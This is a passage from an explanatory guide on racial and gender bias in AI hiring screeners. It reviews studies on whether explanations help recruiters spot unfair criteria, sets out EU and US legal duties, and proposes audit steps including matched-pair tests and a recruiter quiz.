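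Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of applications from White candidates, 56.8% from Hispanic candidates, 53.3% from Asian candidates and 52.5% from Black candidates. The ratio for Black candidates is therefore 0.90, which is well above the threshold, and researchers at pymetrics had earlier reported a similar result. But under US guidelines, discrimination is assessed separately for each job. Of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 82 (10.6%) showed adverse impact against them. The figure for Asian applicants was 5.3%. Both percentages are corrected for the false positives that come from testing hundreds of positions.

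The affected positions received 26% of all applications from Black candidates and 15% of those from Asian candidates. If the models had recommended these candidates at the same rate as the most successful group, about 40,800 more applications would have passed screening.

The researchers' own summary, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, illustrates the problem with a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. With invented numbers, it might look like this:

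| | Black applicants passed | White applicants passed | Impact ratio for Black applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 1.0 |
| Finance | 20 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.5 |
| Both together | 80 of 200 | 80 of 200 | 1.0 |

*Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) quotes Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, as saying that this is roughly the pattern they found. But the paper's figures suggest that large reversals were uncommon, since only four positions showed adverse impact against White applicants. The many positions with small gaps probably diluted the ones with large gaps. Either way, an employer that asks a vendor for one overall ratio learns little about its own jobs.

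The summary also states that 26% of Black applicants applied to an affected position, and Dunham repeats this. The paper gives 26% as the share of applications and 31% as the share of applicants. The difference hardly matters here, but it shows that even specialists can attach a percentage to the wrong group.

Averages can also hide adverse impact on subgroups. Only 0.6% of women's applications went to positions with adverse impact against women. But when Bommasani and colleagues divided applicants by both race and sex, 44% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact against Black women. Part of the increase may come from the method, because the test for adverse impact compares each group with the group that has the highest pass rate, and that rate tends to be higher when applicants are divided into many small groups.

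Dividing the data more finely can leave too little in each group to test. More than half of the positions had too little data to test for adverse impact on Black applicants, partly because about 60% of applicants did not state their race. An employer with a dozen applicants per job may never have enough data, and would have to combine similar jobs and accept that the average could hide adverse impact in individual jobs.

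The study covers one vendor and an unusual kind of test, so other screening models may do better or worse. It also does not measure how good the applicants were, so the affected positions could resemble either case A or case B.

An employer's own figures also can't show what happens to rejected people elsewhere. A recruiter looking at one company's dashboard would see someone rejected by every employer as a single ordinary rejection. Among people who applied to ten positions that used pymetrics, 4% were recommended for none of them, more than if the decisions were independent. In a simulation, applicants had to try 25 of the vendor's models to bring the risk of rejection by all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models had decided independently.

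## Whether explanations help people notice a bad criterion

Counts of who passes can show an employer that a model disadvantages a group, but a recruiter usually looks at one applicant at a time. Supporters hope explanations will help the recruiter notice an unfair or irrelevant criterion while reviewing that applicant. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, quote one claim that explanations enable people "to identify and address fairness and other issues", but they saw no reliable evidence that existing methods achieve this.

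An explanation can help only if it shows the criterion, the reader recognises the criterion as bad, and the reader acts on it in a way that improves the decision. Suppose the bad criterion in Ben's formula is the penalty for employment gaps, which lowers women's scores by 12 points more than men's on average. The recruiter would have to see the penalty, realise that it falls mainly on women, and change the right results.

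### An accurate account that omits the gap

Suppose that all the applicants belong to a professional association, which suspends their membership whenever they are out of work. The months without membership then always equal the months of employment gap, so the vendor could describe the model like this:

**Score = 40 + 3 × years of experience − 2 × months without membership + 10 if certified**

This gives everyone the right score, including Ben's 54, although the model doesn't use membership. A recruiter who would have questioned a penalty for gaps might accept one for letting a membership lapse.

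Researchers often judge such accounts by their fidelity, which is the share of people for whom the account and the model give the same result. The membership formula has a fidelity of 100%, even though it misdescribes how the model works. Only an unusual applicant could reveal the mismatch. If the association had let Ben stay a member during his gap, the vendor's formula would give him 40 + 24 + 10 = 74 and an interview, while the model would still reject him. Even if the two formulas disagreed about 2 applicants in 100, the vendor could truthfully advertise a fidelity of 98%.

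Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, used two perfectly matched factors in the same way to prove that an account with perfect fidelity can leave out a factor the model uses. When the match is imperfect, their mathematics limits how often the best cleaned-up account disagrees with the model:

**Disagreement ≤ a + 2r + c**

Here *a* is how often the best unrestricted account disagrees with the model, *r* is how often the model disagrees with the best substitute that doesn't use the forbidden factors, and *c* is the extra disagreement from keeping those factors out of a readable account of the substitute. With values of 1%, 2% and 0, an account that leaves out the forbidden factors would disagree with the model on at most 5% of people. The better the remaining factors can stand in for the forbidden ones, the smaller *r* is and the easier it is to hide a bad factor.

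Schoeffer and colleagues credit Aïvodji et al. (2019) with the term "fairwashing" for misleading people in this way. Explanations can also mislead people when no one intends to deceive them. When two factors overlap, explanation software may attribute the result to the more innocent one, and the reasons that language models write often leave out sex or religion.

### Law students and a model for bail

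Lakkaraju and Bastani tested how much such an explanation affects trust. They first asked 47 law students which of 37 facts about a defendant should count in a bail decision. The students most often wanted to exclude race and sex, and to include previous time in jail and failures to appear in court. The researchers then built a model that used race and sex but not jail history or failures to appear.

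Next, 41 of the students each saw either the model itself or one of three explanations of it. The researchers asked these students whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the student saw | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| Account with race, sex, jail and missed court dates | 98.9% | 10% |
| Account with none of these four | 97.3% | 70% |
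| Account with jail and missed court dates only | 98.2% | 88% |

The most trusted account was misleading because it left out factors the model used and added factors it didn't. A warning that the accounts showed only correlations did not stop people from trusting it. Each version had only about ten students, so the 9.1% is presumably one person out of eleven, but chance is unlikely to explain a difference this large.

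Nearly all the students in the experiment refused to trust the model when race and sex were visible, so they could recognise an obviously bad criterion. Six other students could query the explanation software, for instance by asking how the model treated defendants of different races, and only one of them trusted the model. Six people is a very small sample, and a vendor that wanted to hide something would be unlikely to supply software that answers such questions accurately.

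### When the bad criterion is a proxy

A bad criterion is harder to recognise when it is a proxy. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2023) compared a lending model that used the borrower's sex with one that used the borrower's university. The researchers took about 14,000 real loans and assigned each borrower an invented sex, so that women repaid late more often than men. For the university model, they also assigned each borrower a university, including some women's colleges. The first model learned to mark down women, and the second learned to mark down women's colleges.

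The 350 participants, recruited online in the United States, judged ten borrowers while seeing the model's predictions. The model approved three of the five men and two of the five women, an impact ratio of 0.67. Some participants also saw a chart of how much each factor contributed. The researchers then told everyone that the model failed the four-fifths rule, and told some of those in the university version which universities were associated with women. Finally, everyone judged ten more borrowers.

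The chart helped people notice that the model was unfair when it used sex openly, but had no significant effect on how fair they thought it was when it used the applicant's university. In both versions, people who saw the chart approved fewer women than people who didn't. One participant wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college", apparently adopting the model's assessment of the school.

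The results for the university version show what the chart and the extra information each contributed:

| Help | Compared with | Noticed unfairness | Women's approvals relative to men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chart | No chart, nothing disclosed | No clear change | Fell |
| Bias and link disclosed, no chart | Same people before disclosure | More often | No clear change |
| Bias and link disclosed, with chart | Same people before disclosure | More often | Rose |
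| Chart and both disclosures | No chart, nothing disclosed | More often | No clear change |

The disclosures therefore seem to have undone the harm from the chart, but not to have made decisions fairer than they were without the chart or the disclosures. Everyone had some disclosure when judging the second ten borrowers, so practice may explain part of the rise in the third row. Practice probably doesn't explain all of the rise, because people without the chart had the same practice and their decisions did not become significantly fairer.

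Goyal and colleagues suspect that the chart helped people rationalise the model's decisions. That would fit the apartment experiment described earlier, in which people who could see the weight that caused an absurd price corrected that price less. The effect may also persist. According to Goyal and colleagues, Wang et al. found that explanations led people to make more unfair decisions even after the model and its explanations were gone.

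The chart also made decisions more accurate in both versions. The researchers had built the data so that women repaid late more often, so following the biased model probably improved accuracy. An employer that checked only whether its recruiters' decisions had become more accurate would have considered the chart a success.

Some participants knew about the bias and still deferred to the model. One wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to". Others forgot which universities were women's colleges, which a label on the screen could easily fix. In every condition, with or without a chart, the participants' decisions were fairer than the model's, so human review helped somewhat.

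Even a reader who understands a proxy may not know what to do about a particular person. Suppose a recruiter learns that the gap penalty disadvantages women as a group, then reviews Ben, a man with a long gap. Restoring his 20 points would be consistent, but restoring points only to women would create a new rule based on sex. Goyal and colleagues' participants had a similar difficulty because they saw borrowers one at a time and could not tell which women most deserved a different result.

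### More overrides but no better choices

Schoeffer and colleagues tested what people do when they can see a suspicious criterion. They asked 600 people, recruited online, to read 14 short biographies and decide whether each person was a professor or a teacher. An AI system recommended an answer for each biography and was right about eight of them. Its six mistakes all followed stereotypes, with three female professors classified as teachers and three male teachers as professors. Participants earned five pence for each correct answer.

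One group saw only the recommendations. A second group also saw highlighted words from a model that relied on relevant terms, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten". A third saw highlights from a model that relied on words associated with a person's sex, such as "husband" and "dance". Both models made the same 14 recommendations, so only the apparent reasons differed.

People noticed when a model's explanations contained gendered words instead of relevant ones. Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?* reports that they rated this model's fairness at 2.54 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.53 for the other model, and were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override it. But their decisions were no more accurate. Accuracy was 59.5% without explanations, 56.9% with relevant words and 58.0% with gendered words, and these differences were not significant. Accepting all 14 recommendations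 would have scored 57%.

Extra overrides can leave accuracy unchanged because some of them replace right answers with wrong ones:

**Correct answers = correct recommendations + wrong ones overridden − correct ones overridden**

People could see from the highlighted words that the model used a bad criterion, but not which recommendations were wrong because of it. Those who thought the model least fair overrode 52% of its recommendations, compared with 31% among those who thought it fairest, but the ratio of good overrides to bad ones was about the same in both groups. If the model makes 8 correct recommendations, a person who overrides three wrong ones and three correct ones still makes 8 correct decisions, the same as someone who overrides none.

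The overrides did change who was misjudged. Without explanations, people mistook 41.3% of the women professors for teachers, but only 21.9% of the men. Explanations that showed gendered words cut this difference from about 19 percentage points to 9.7, because people misjudged fewer women and more men. An employer might reasonably prefer that result, but its recruiters would not have learned to spot the model's errors.

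When the explanations highlighted relevant words, the difference between women and men grew. This is the more worrying result for hiring, because people who saw no gendered words considered the model fairer and overrode it less, even though it made exactly the same stereotyped mistakes as the other model.

The participants were not recruiters, and the system was wrong far more often than most employers would tolerate. With a system that is right 95% of the time, overriding more recommendations without being able to tell which are wrong would do more harm than it did in this study.

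### Real explanations against random ones

An explanation can also fail because readers see in it what they already believed. In *Creating Healthy Friction* (Schellingerhout, Barile and Tintarev, 2024), ten job seekers, ten recruiters and ten company representatives each chose the best match from a list of five recommended candidates or vacancies. They did this twice, once with the model's real explanations and once with explanations that gave each fact a random importance.

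The real explanations did not do significantly better than random ones on any measure. On a scale from 0 to 3, the choices averaged 1.03 for correctness with real explanations and 1.33 with random ones. Trust averaged 6.65 out of 10 with real explanations and 6.36 with random ones. Many participants named work experience as the model's main argument even when the random explanation gave it less weight than average. A recruiter who reads explanations this way would overlook a strange criterion because they would be looking at the sensible one they expected.

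The test was too small to prove that the explanations were useless. Everyone saw the same five options both times, and only seven of the 30 people changed their choice. The random explanations also listed true facts about the candidates. In the written versions, the real and random explanations often differed mainly in whether they called a fact "somewhat important" or "very important". Recruiters need that wording to understand how the model weighs its criteria, but most people missed it.

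### Following a biased recommendation

Many products show a recommendation with no useful explanation, and employers rely on the recruiter to correct any bias. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested this arrangement with 528 people recruited online. For each job, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were White men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, all with similar qualifications. The fifth was clearly unqualified, so anyone paying attention had to choose two people from one pair and one from the other.

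The table shows how often people chose both White candidates for high-status jobs, as estimated by the researchers' statistical model.

| AI recommendations | Chose both White candidates |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| Balanced | 49% |
| Usually favoured White candidates | 75% |
| Always favoured White candidates | 90% |
| Usually favoured the other candidates | 25% |
| Always favoured the other candidates | 9% |

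In the "usually" conditions, which the researchers based on how real language models had ranked CVs, people favoured White candidates at almost exactly the rate the AI did. They resisted slightly when the AI always favoured one group. Even people who called the recommendations poor were influenced by them. When the AI always favoured non-White candidates, these people were 44.6% less likely to favour White candidates than they were without AI.

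This is strong evidence that a human reviewer doesn't automatically remove a bad criterion, but weaker evidence about what people do once they recognise one, because nobody warned the participants or showed them the AI's reasons. Each person saw each level of bias only once, so they had little chance to notice a pattern. The candidates were equally qualified, so following the AI never meant choosing a worse candidate.

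There isn't much reason to expect experienced recruiters to do better. Hiring experience made no clear difference in this experiment, though probably few participants were professional recruiters. *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* (2024) cites research in which even experienced recruiters who were sceptical of AI tended to accept its inconsistent recommendations.

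Wilson and colleagues also had some people take a test of their unconscious associations between race and status before reading the CVs. Taking the test first seemed to increase choices that went against stereotypes by about 13%, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

### Screeners who knew the case

People have corrected a model more successfully in child welfare. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied hotline workers who decide which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. Their tool sometimes displayed incorrect risk scores, and the workers were less likely to follow those scores, even when overriding one required a supervisor's approval.

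According to *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020), they could do this because the tool was miscalculating facts about families' earlier contact with child welfare, and the workers could look up the correct history in other data systems. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) notes that the decisions of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which scores such reports, would have been racially biased on their own, and that workers reduced the bias by overriding erroneous ones.

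These findings come from trained staff working on real cases, so they deserve more weight than results from a short online task. But the workers may not have identified a bad criterion. The software may have miscalculated a good factor, such as a family's history, and someone who knows the family can see that the score is wrong without knowing how the model works. The findings therefore support giving people information and the freedom to disagree more than they support giving them explanations.

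A recruiter could use the same kind of knowledge to correct a bad criterion. A recruiter who knows why Ben was out of work may have reason to discount the penalty, whether or not a chart shows it, but one who sees only a score and a summary may never learn why he was out of work.

A model can also correct its users' judgment. *Better Together*, a field experiment in child protection (unrelated to the paper of the same name on micro1's interviews), found that giving workers a risk score reduced racial disparities in investigations of low-risk children. The score may have led workers to compare low-scoring Black children with other low-risk children instead of relying on a stereotype. An employer worried about a model's criteria should therefore also ask what criteria its recruiters use without one.

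### When explanations reduce over-reliance

Explanations sometimes reduce over-reliance, which means following a model's output when it is wrong. Vasconcelos et al. (2023), as cited by Schoeffer and colleagues, argue that the effect depends on how much easier an explanation makes it to check the answer. Wilson and colleagues report that the same researchers found explanations more valuable for difficult tasks. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) points out that people also have to engage with an explanation closely enough to use it for checking.

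Factor-importance charts do badly by this standard. A bar of −16 for Ben's gap doesn't help a recruiter check whether he would be good at the job. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) reports that such explanations rarely help people rely on AI appropriately, although explanations can make them more confident in their decisions. Talenteria's note that a programmer lacked Java and C# does better, because anyone can check it against the applicant's answer in seconds. Participants in Schellingerhout and colleagues' study asked for explanations like this, with each job requirement set beside the matching fact in the CV.

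A reason that is easy to check mostly helps people catch mistakes in how a criterion was applied. If the screen shows that a candidate has a ten-month employment gap and the model allows at most seven, the recruiter can confirm both numbers and feel reassured without asking why gaps should count at all.

Past cases might help a recruiter judge whether a model is right to penalize long employment gaps. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) describes a task in which people guess someone's profession from a biography. The display shows them two similar people, along with the AI's prediction and the actual profession for each. A recruiter could similarly check how earlier applicants with long gaps turned out. If most did well, that would be a good reason to doubt the penalty. But if the model rejects most applicants with long gaps, the recruiter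 will have few outcomes to check.

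## How to give an accurate account and check that it was understood

An employer that explains a screening model to its recruiters still has to check what they understood. European and American laws increasingly require employers and vendors to explain these models, but do little to ensure that anyone understands the explanations.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act treats software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Most duties for such systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

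From that date, according to the text on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, vendors must make a system transparent enough for employers to interpret its output. They must also supply instructions that are "comprehensible to deployers", the Act's term for organisations that use a system. The instructions must give the system's intended purpose and accuracy and, "when appropriate", information about its training data and its performance for particular groups. But the intended purpose can differ from the target, which is what the system learned to predict. A vendor could write that its system ranks applicants by suitability without mentioning that its target was past invitations to interview.

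The European Commission's *Article 14* requires vendors to design the system so that the people overseeing it are "enabled" to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, remain aware that they may over-rely on it, and override it. The Commission's *Article 26* requires employers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to inform applicants about their use of a high-risk system. Neither article requires evidence that a recruiter understands the system, though a regulator might decide that "competence" implies some kind of check.

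The July amendment also weakened employers' more general duty to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Employers now only have to take measures to support AI literacy, and Cuatrecasas notes that the new wording expressly does not require anyone to reach a specific level. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites the burden on smaller companies. Cuatrecasas also describes a grace period, under which vendors can keep selling a system that was lawfully on the market before December 2027 without new obligations until they significantly change its design. It is unclear how this would work for a vendor like Talenteria, which releases a new version about once a month.

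Rejected applicants have a separate right under the European Commission's *Article 86*. If a decision significantly affects them, they can ask the employer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of a high-risk system's role in it and of the decision's main elements. *Article 86* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date. The new timetable, reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, postponed the rules that define which systems are high-risk, but not this right. An employer could therefore argue that the right doesn't apply to any system until December 2027, and it is unclear whether that argument would succeed.

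### The Dun & Bradstreet ruling

Applicants in the EU already have a right under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union on case C-203/22, summarises a ruling on what this means. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated the customer's credit standing too low.

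The Court ruled that the company responsible must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because an algorithm is not a concise or intelligible explanation. It could be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

Printing the formula would probably not be enough for Ben, but adding that he would have got an interview with a seven-month gap would help. The word "actually" also seems to rule out an account like the membership formula, which gave every applicant the right score but misdescribed the model. For the same reason, a paragraph written by a language model should not count unless somebody has checked that it matches what determined the verdict.

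What-if statements may not work as well as the Court hopes. In the health study described earlier, people correctly answered only 53% of the questions that such a statement could settle. The ruling requires an explanation that the person can understand, but the press release mentions no duty to check that they understood it.

### Rules in the United States

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the new law covers automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions about people. It applies from 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it.

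Colorado dropped the earlier law's duty of care and annual impact assessments but kept disclosure and record-keeping duties, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Particle.news's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law and Replaces 2024 Rules* adds that companies must give people a plain-language explanation and provide meaningful human review. None of these duties requires companies to test whether people understood the explanation. The details may change because the attorney general has until 1 January to adopt disclosure rules, as Greenberg Traurig notes in *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act*.

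As adopted, New York City's law requires a yearly bias audit and a notice to candidates, Illinois requires employers to disclose their use of AI in hiring decisions, and California's civil rights regulations apply discrimination law to automated tools. These rules don't require employers to test a recruiter's understanding either. Employers should check the current texts, since Colorado's reversal shows how quickly such rules can change.

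### Seven steps and the evidence for them

An employer that wants its recruiters to understand a model therefore has to do more than these laws require. None of the experiments described earlier tested the whole procedure below, but most of its steps have some supporting evidence.

| Step | Closest evidence | What the evidence leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the target and the training data | The program at St George's copied the bias in past decisions, and its owners were surprised | Whether managers who know the target use the scores differently |
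| 2. Show one global and one local explanation | Child welfare screeners wanted reasons for the case in front of them; HR managers did worse with ranking criteria alone | Whether the two work better together |
| 3. Write beside each what it does not show | Readers often fail to notice what an explanation leaves out | Whether written limits prevent over-reading |
| 4. Enter the same application several times | Two commercial platforms scored identical CVs differently | Whether recruiters would rely less on an unstable score |
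| 5. Enter pairs of applications that differ in one factor | Such pairs exposed influences that written reasons omitted | Whether employers without technical staff can run the test well |
| 6. Count who passes, job by job | One vendor's overall ratio hid 82 positions with adverse impact | Whether managers would act on the counts |
| 7. Ask readers to predict results before they rely on the tool | Lenders who saw their test results became less overconfident | Whether their later decisions improve |

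Steps 4 to 6 produce facts about the model, so they are useful even if no recruiter reads the results. Steps 1 to 3 and step 7 are useful only if they change what people believe or do, and the evidence for them is weaker.

### Stating the limits of an explanation

The third step comes from Xuan and colleagues' *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024), the journal version of their health study. They recommend stating an explanation's limits and adding a second explanation to cover what the first leaves out, but their experiment didn't test either recommendation. They also cite research by Bove and colleagues in which people understood more when shown several what-if statements. Ben's account should therefore mention both the shorter gap and the extra experience.

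Two experiments described earlier tested warnings. Pointing out an apartment's unusual combination of rooms seemed to work, but telling people that accounts of a bail model showed only correlations did not. The first warning was about a specific feature to look at, while the second was general, and people may not have known how to apply it. Specific warnings probably work better, although the two experiments differed in too many ways to be sure.

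People can also miss a warning altogether. Before their main study, Verheyden and colleagues tested their fairness dashboard on four HR employees and a job seeker, and found that warnings about small groups went unnoticed. They then hid the results for those groups and showed only the group's name, size and the words "not enough data". Removing a number that would mislead most readers is safer than adding a caution.

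The same trial exposed four other problems, including a worked example that led to a misreading of how one measure was calculated. Five people are too few to prove that a page is clear, but they can reveal problems like these. An employer could run a similar trial in an afternoon.

### Repeating an application, then changing it

The repeats should come first, because a difference between two applications means little until the employer knows how much the score varies for one.

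Suppose Ben's score varies randomly and he reaches the pass mark 12% of the time. The chance of ten rejections in ten attempts is 0.88¹⁰, or 28%, so ten identical decisions would not show that the model is consistent. With 25 attempts, the chance of all rejections falls to 4%. If the system displays scores as well as decisions, a few attempts will usually reveal the variation.

To run a matched pair, the employer copies an application, changes one factor, and submits both versions. If scores for the same application have a standard deviation of *s*, and each version goes through *n* times, the typical error in the difference between the two averages is:

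**Standard error = s × √(2 ÷ n)**

With a standard deviation of five points and one run of each version, the difference between versions has an error of 7.1 points, more than three times the 2-point effect of a month's gap. Reducing the error to one point would take 50 runs of each version. The effect of removing Ben's entire gap is much easier to detect, because the expected difference is 20 points and four runs of each version give an error of only 3.5.

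One pair shows how the model treats one application. Testing for a general preference requires many different applications, especially if the system returns only a yes or no. If a factor makes no difference, five flips would all go the same way by chance 6% of the time, and six flips 3% of the time.

Arcuschin and colleagues found that unmentioned factors changed about three to five in every hundred hiring decisions. If five in a hundred flip, all in the same direction, the employer would need to test about 120 pairs to expect six flips. With twenty pairs, the employer would probably see one flip or none, and might wrongly conclude that the model was fair. Testing applications near the cutoff saves work because they flip more easily, but it exaggerates how many applicants the factor affects overall.

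Changing only one factor in a written CV can be difficult. To change an applicant's sex, the employer has to change the name and pronouns, and perhaps a mention of a "women's chess club", without making the applicant seem more or less qualified. Someone else should read both versions before the employer submits them to the model. The employer should use a test vacancy so that the copies don't compete with real applicants in a ranking.

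A matched pair tests the whole chain of software, so it can't show which part caused a difference. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical chain, in which software first extracts the facts from the CV. If a CV with a gap scores lower than its match, the model may penalise gaps, or the first step may have misread the dates. The applicant loses points either way, but the employer would need a different fix for each problem.

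Counting who passes requires information about applicants that the employer may not have. EU law gives special protection to data on characteristics such as ethnicity and religion. Cuatrecasas reports that the July amendment allows vendors and employers to use such data to detect bias, but only when strictly necessary and when synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias. The amendment doesn't require anyone to look for bias.

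### A one-page account of Ben's model

This is what a manager could receive about the formula that rejected Ben. The employer, the figures and the test results are invented.

**Technician screening score, version 3, in use since 1 September**

| What we know | What this does not tell you |
|---|---|
| **What it predicts.** Whether our recruiters would have invited the applicant to interview. It learned this from 3,000 applications we received between 2019 and 2024. | Who will do the job well. We have no performance ratings for people we did not hire. |
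| **How it scores everyone.** Start with 40 points. Add 3 for each year of experience and 10 for a certificate. Subtract 2 for each month of employment gap. Applicants with 60 or more get an interview. | Why gaps count against people. Software found this pattern in our past decisions, and nobody chose it as a policy. The score also does not measure reliability, which our advertisement asks for. |
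| **One example.** Ben has 8 years of experience, a 10-month gap and a certificate. He scored 54. He would have passed with a 7-month gap, or with 10 years of experience. | The longest gap we accept. That depends on the applicant's experience and certificate. |
| **Who passed last year.** 40 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women. Women's gaps averaged 9 months and men's averaged 3. The score does not use sex. | Whether the women we rejected could have done the job. |
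| **What our tests found.** Ben's application scored 54 all 25 times we entered it. Without the gap, it scored 74. | How the next version will behave. We will repeat the tests before we use it. |

*Read the application before you look at the score. If you know why someone was out of work, you may overrule the score. Write down your reason.*

The page leaves out the factor-importance chart and the impact ratio that vendors like to show. The lengths of the chart's bars would depend on a reference applicant whom the reader can't see. People easily read the impact ratio backwards, so the page gives the numbers of men and women who passed instead. The instruction to read the application first is a remedy that the apartment experiments suggested.

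A language model has no formula to print, so its page would need the test results in the second row. For example, the page could report that removing a ten-month gap changed 9 of 120 decisions, all from rejection to interview. It should also name the model version and include the prompt, since changing either could change the criteria.

### Five questions for the reader

Verheyden and colleagues found no established test of whether people understand fairness measures, so they wrote their own. It included factual questions, questions about what the system would do, and open-ended questions worth almost half the marks. Multiple-choice questions had an "I don't know" option, because people can otherwise guess, or recognise a right answer they couldn't have produced themselves.

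The quiz below uses the same three kinds of question. The first four questions should all offer "cannot tell from this page" as an answer, because if only one did, readers could guess that it was the right answer there. Readers can keep the page in front of them, as they would at work.

1. **What does the score predict?**
   *Whether our earlier recruiters would have invited the applicant to interview.*

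2. **Dana has nine years of experience, a five-month gap and no certificate. Will she get an interview?**
   *No. She scores 40 + 27 − 10 = 57.*

3. **Ben would have passed with a seven-month gap. Omar has a seven-month gap, five years of experience and a certificate. Will he get an interview?**
   *No. He scores 40 + 15 − 14 + 10 = 51. Seven months would have been short enough for Ben only because Ben has more experience.*

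4. **Do people with long employment gaps do this job worse than other people?**
   *Cannot tell. The score predicts invitations to interview, not performance.*

5. **A colleague says the score can't put women at a disadvantage because it does not use sex. What would you reply?**
   *A good answer mentions that gaps lower the score and that women's gaps were longer on average, by six months or 12 points. It might add that women passed half as often as men. It should not claim that the page proves the rejected women were as capable as the men.*

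An overall pass mark would be a mistake, because a recruiter who never chooses "cannot tell" could still get four of the five questions right and go on believing that the model has identified who works well. Anyone who misses question 4 should talk it over with somebody before using the model's score. If most people miss the same question, the page is probably the problem and the employer should rewrite it. The numbers in questions 2 and 3 should change from time to time, because colleagues will share the answers.

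### What tests and tutorials have achieved

Chromik and colleagues' study of lenders gives the best evidence for a quiz with answers. People became more modest about their understanding after seeing their results, but not after taking the test alone. An employer should therefore show recruiters the right answers straight away, instead of just recording a score. The study did not show that people became better at judging borrowers. A recruiter who has just done badly might ask more questions, or might ignore the model even when it is right.

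The evidence on training is less encouraging. Verheyden and colleagues' participants spent an average of nine minutes clicking through a tutorial before their first test, and the median score was still below 40%. Everyone took the tutorial, so the study had no comparison group to show how much it taught. The low scores do suggest that a short tutorial is not enough to make people understand a dashboard. An employer might offer roughly that much training to meet the EU's softened duty to support AI literacy.

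An employer with enough recruiters could test whether the extra rows improve or reduce understanding. It could randomly give half of the recruiters the full page and the other half only the first two rows and Ben's example, then ask both groups questions 1 to 4. The extra rows might reduce understanding, since the HR managers in Kalff and Simbeck's study understood less after reading a general description of the ranking criteria.

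### Time, gaming and secrecy

Each participant spent about 71 minutes on Verheyden and colleagues' study, including 25 minutes on the first set of questionnaires, which also asked about their background. A five-question quiz should take much less time, perhaps ten minutes, plus time to mark the written answer. For a team of 20 recruiters, that is roughly half a working day, which is small compared with the time they spend on applications. Each new version of the model needs to be tested again, but the recruiters need a new quiz only when the page changes.

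The page will take more time than it saves if it overloads its readers. Xuan and colleagues suspect that too much information explains why people who saw inside the admissions model did not feel that they understood it better, and why the simple models in Bell and colleagues' study confused people. A shorter page could give recruiters only the scoring rule, its limits and an example, and the test results and pass rates could go to the manager who decides whether to keep the tool.

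Employers also worry that applicants will game the criteria if they learn them. The risk depends on how easy each factor is to fake. An applicant can't easily invent a certificate that the employer checks, but can hide a ten-month gap by listing job dates in years instead of months. If the formula became public, a visible gap might soon show mainly that the applicant hadn't heard about it. But if applicants respond to the formula by earning a certificate that matters for the job, the employer benefits because they are better trained.

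Every applicant can read the job description and tailor a CV to it, so secrecy doesn't prevent gaming. The employer can keep the page for managers internal, though in the EU it may still have to explain individual results to applicants who ask.

Vendors often have trade secrets. Under the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, a company that believes an explanation would reveal one must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person affected by the decision may see. National law can't impose a blanket rule denying access whenever a trade secret is involved. But the right of access belongs to the affected person, so it doesn't help a manager deciding whether to buy the tool.

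A vendor may also not know the answers. Punzi and colleagues worked with a bank to turn the AI Act's requirements into questions for companies that build recruitment systems. They found that a company relying on another firm's language model may be unable to get the technical information it needs to show that it complies, which makes it harder for the employer to oversee the system. They did not evaluate the questions in practice, leaving that to future work.

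The employer can still run repeats and matched pairs and count who passes, because these tests only require submitting applications and seeing the results. Before signing the contract, when the vendor has the most reason to agree, the employer should ask for permission to run them.
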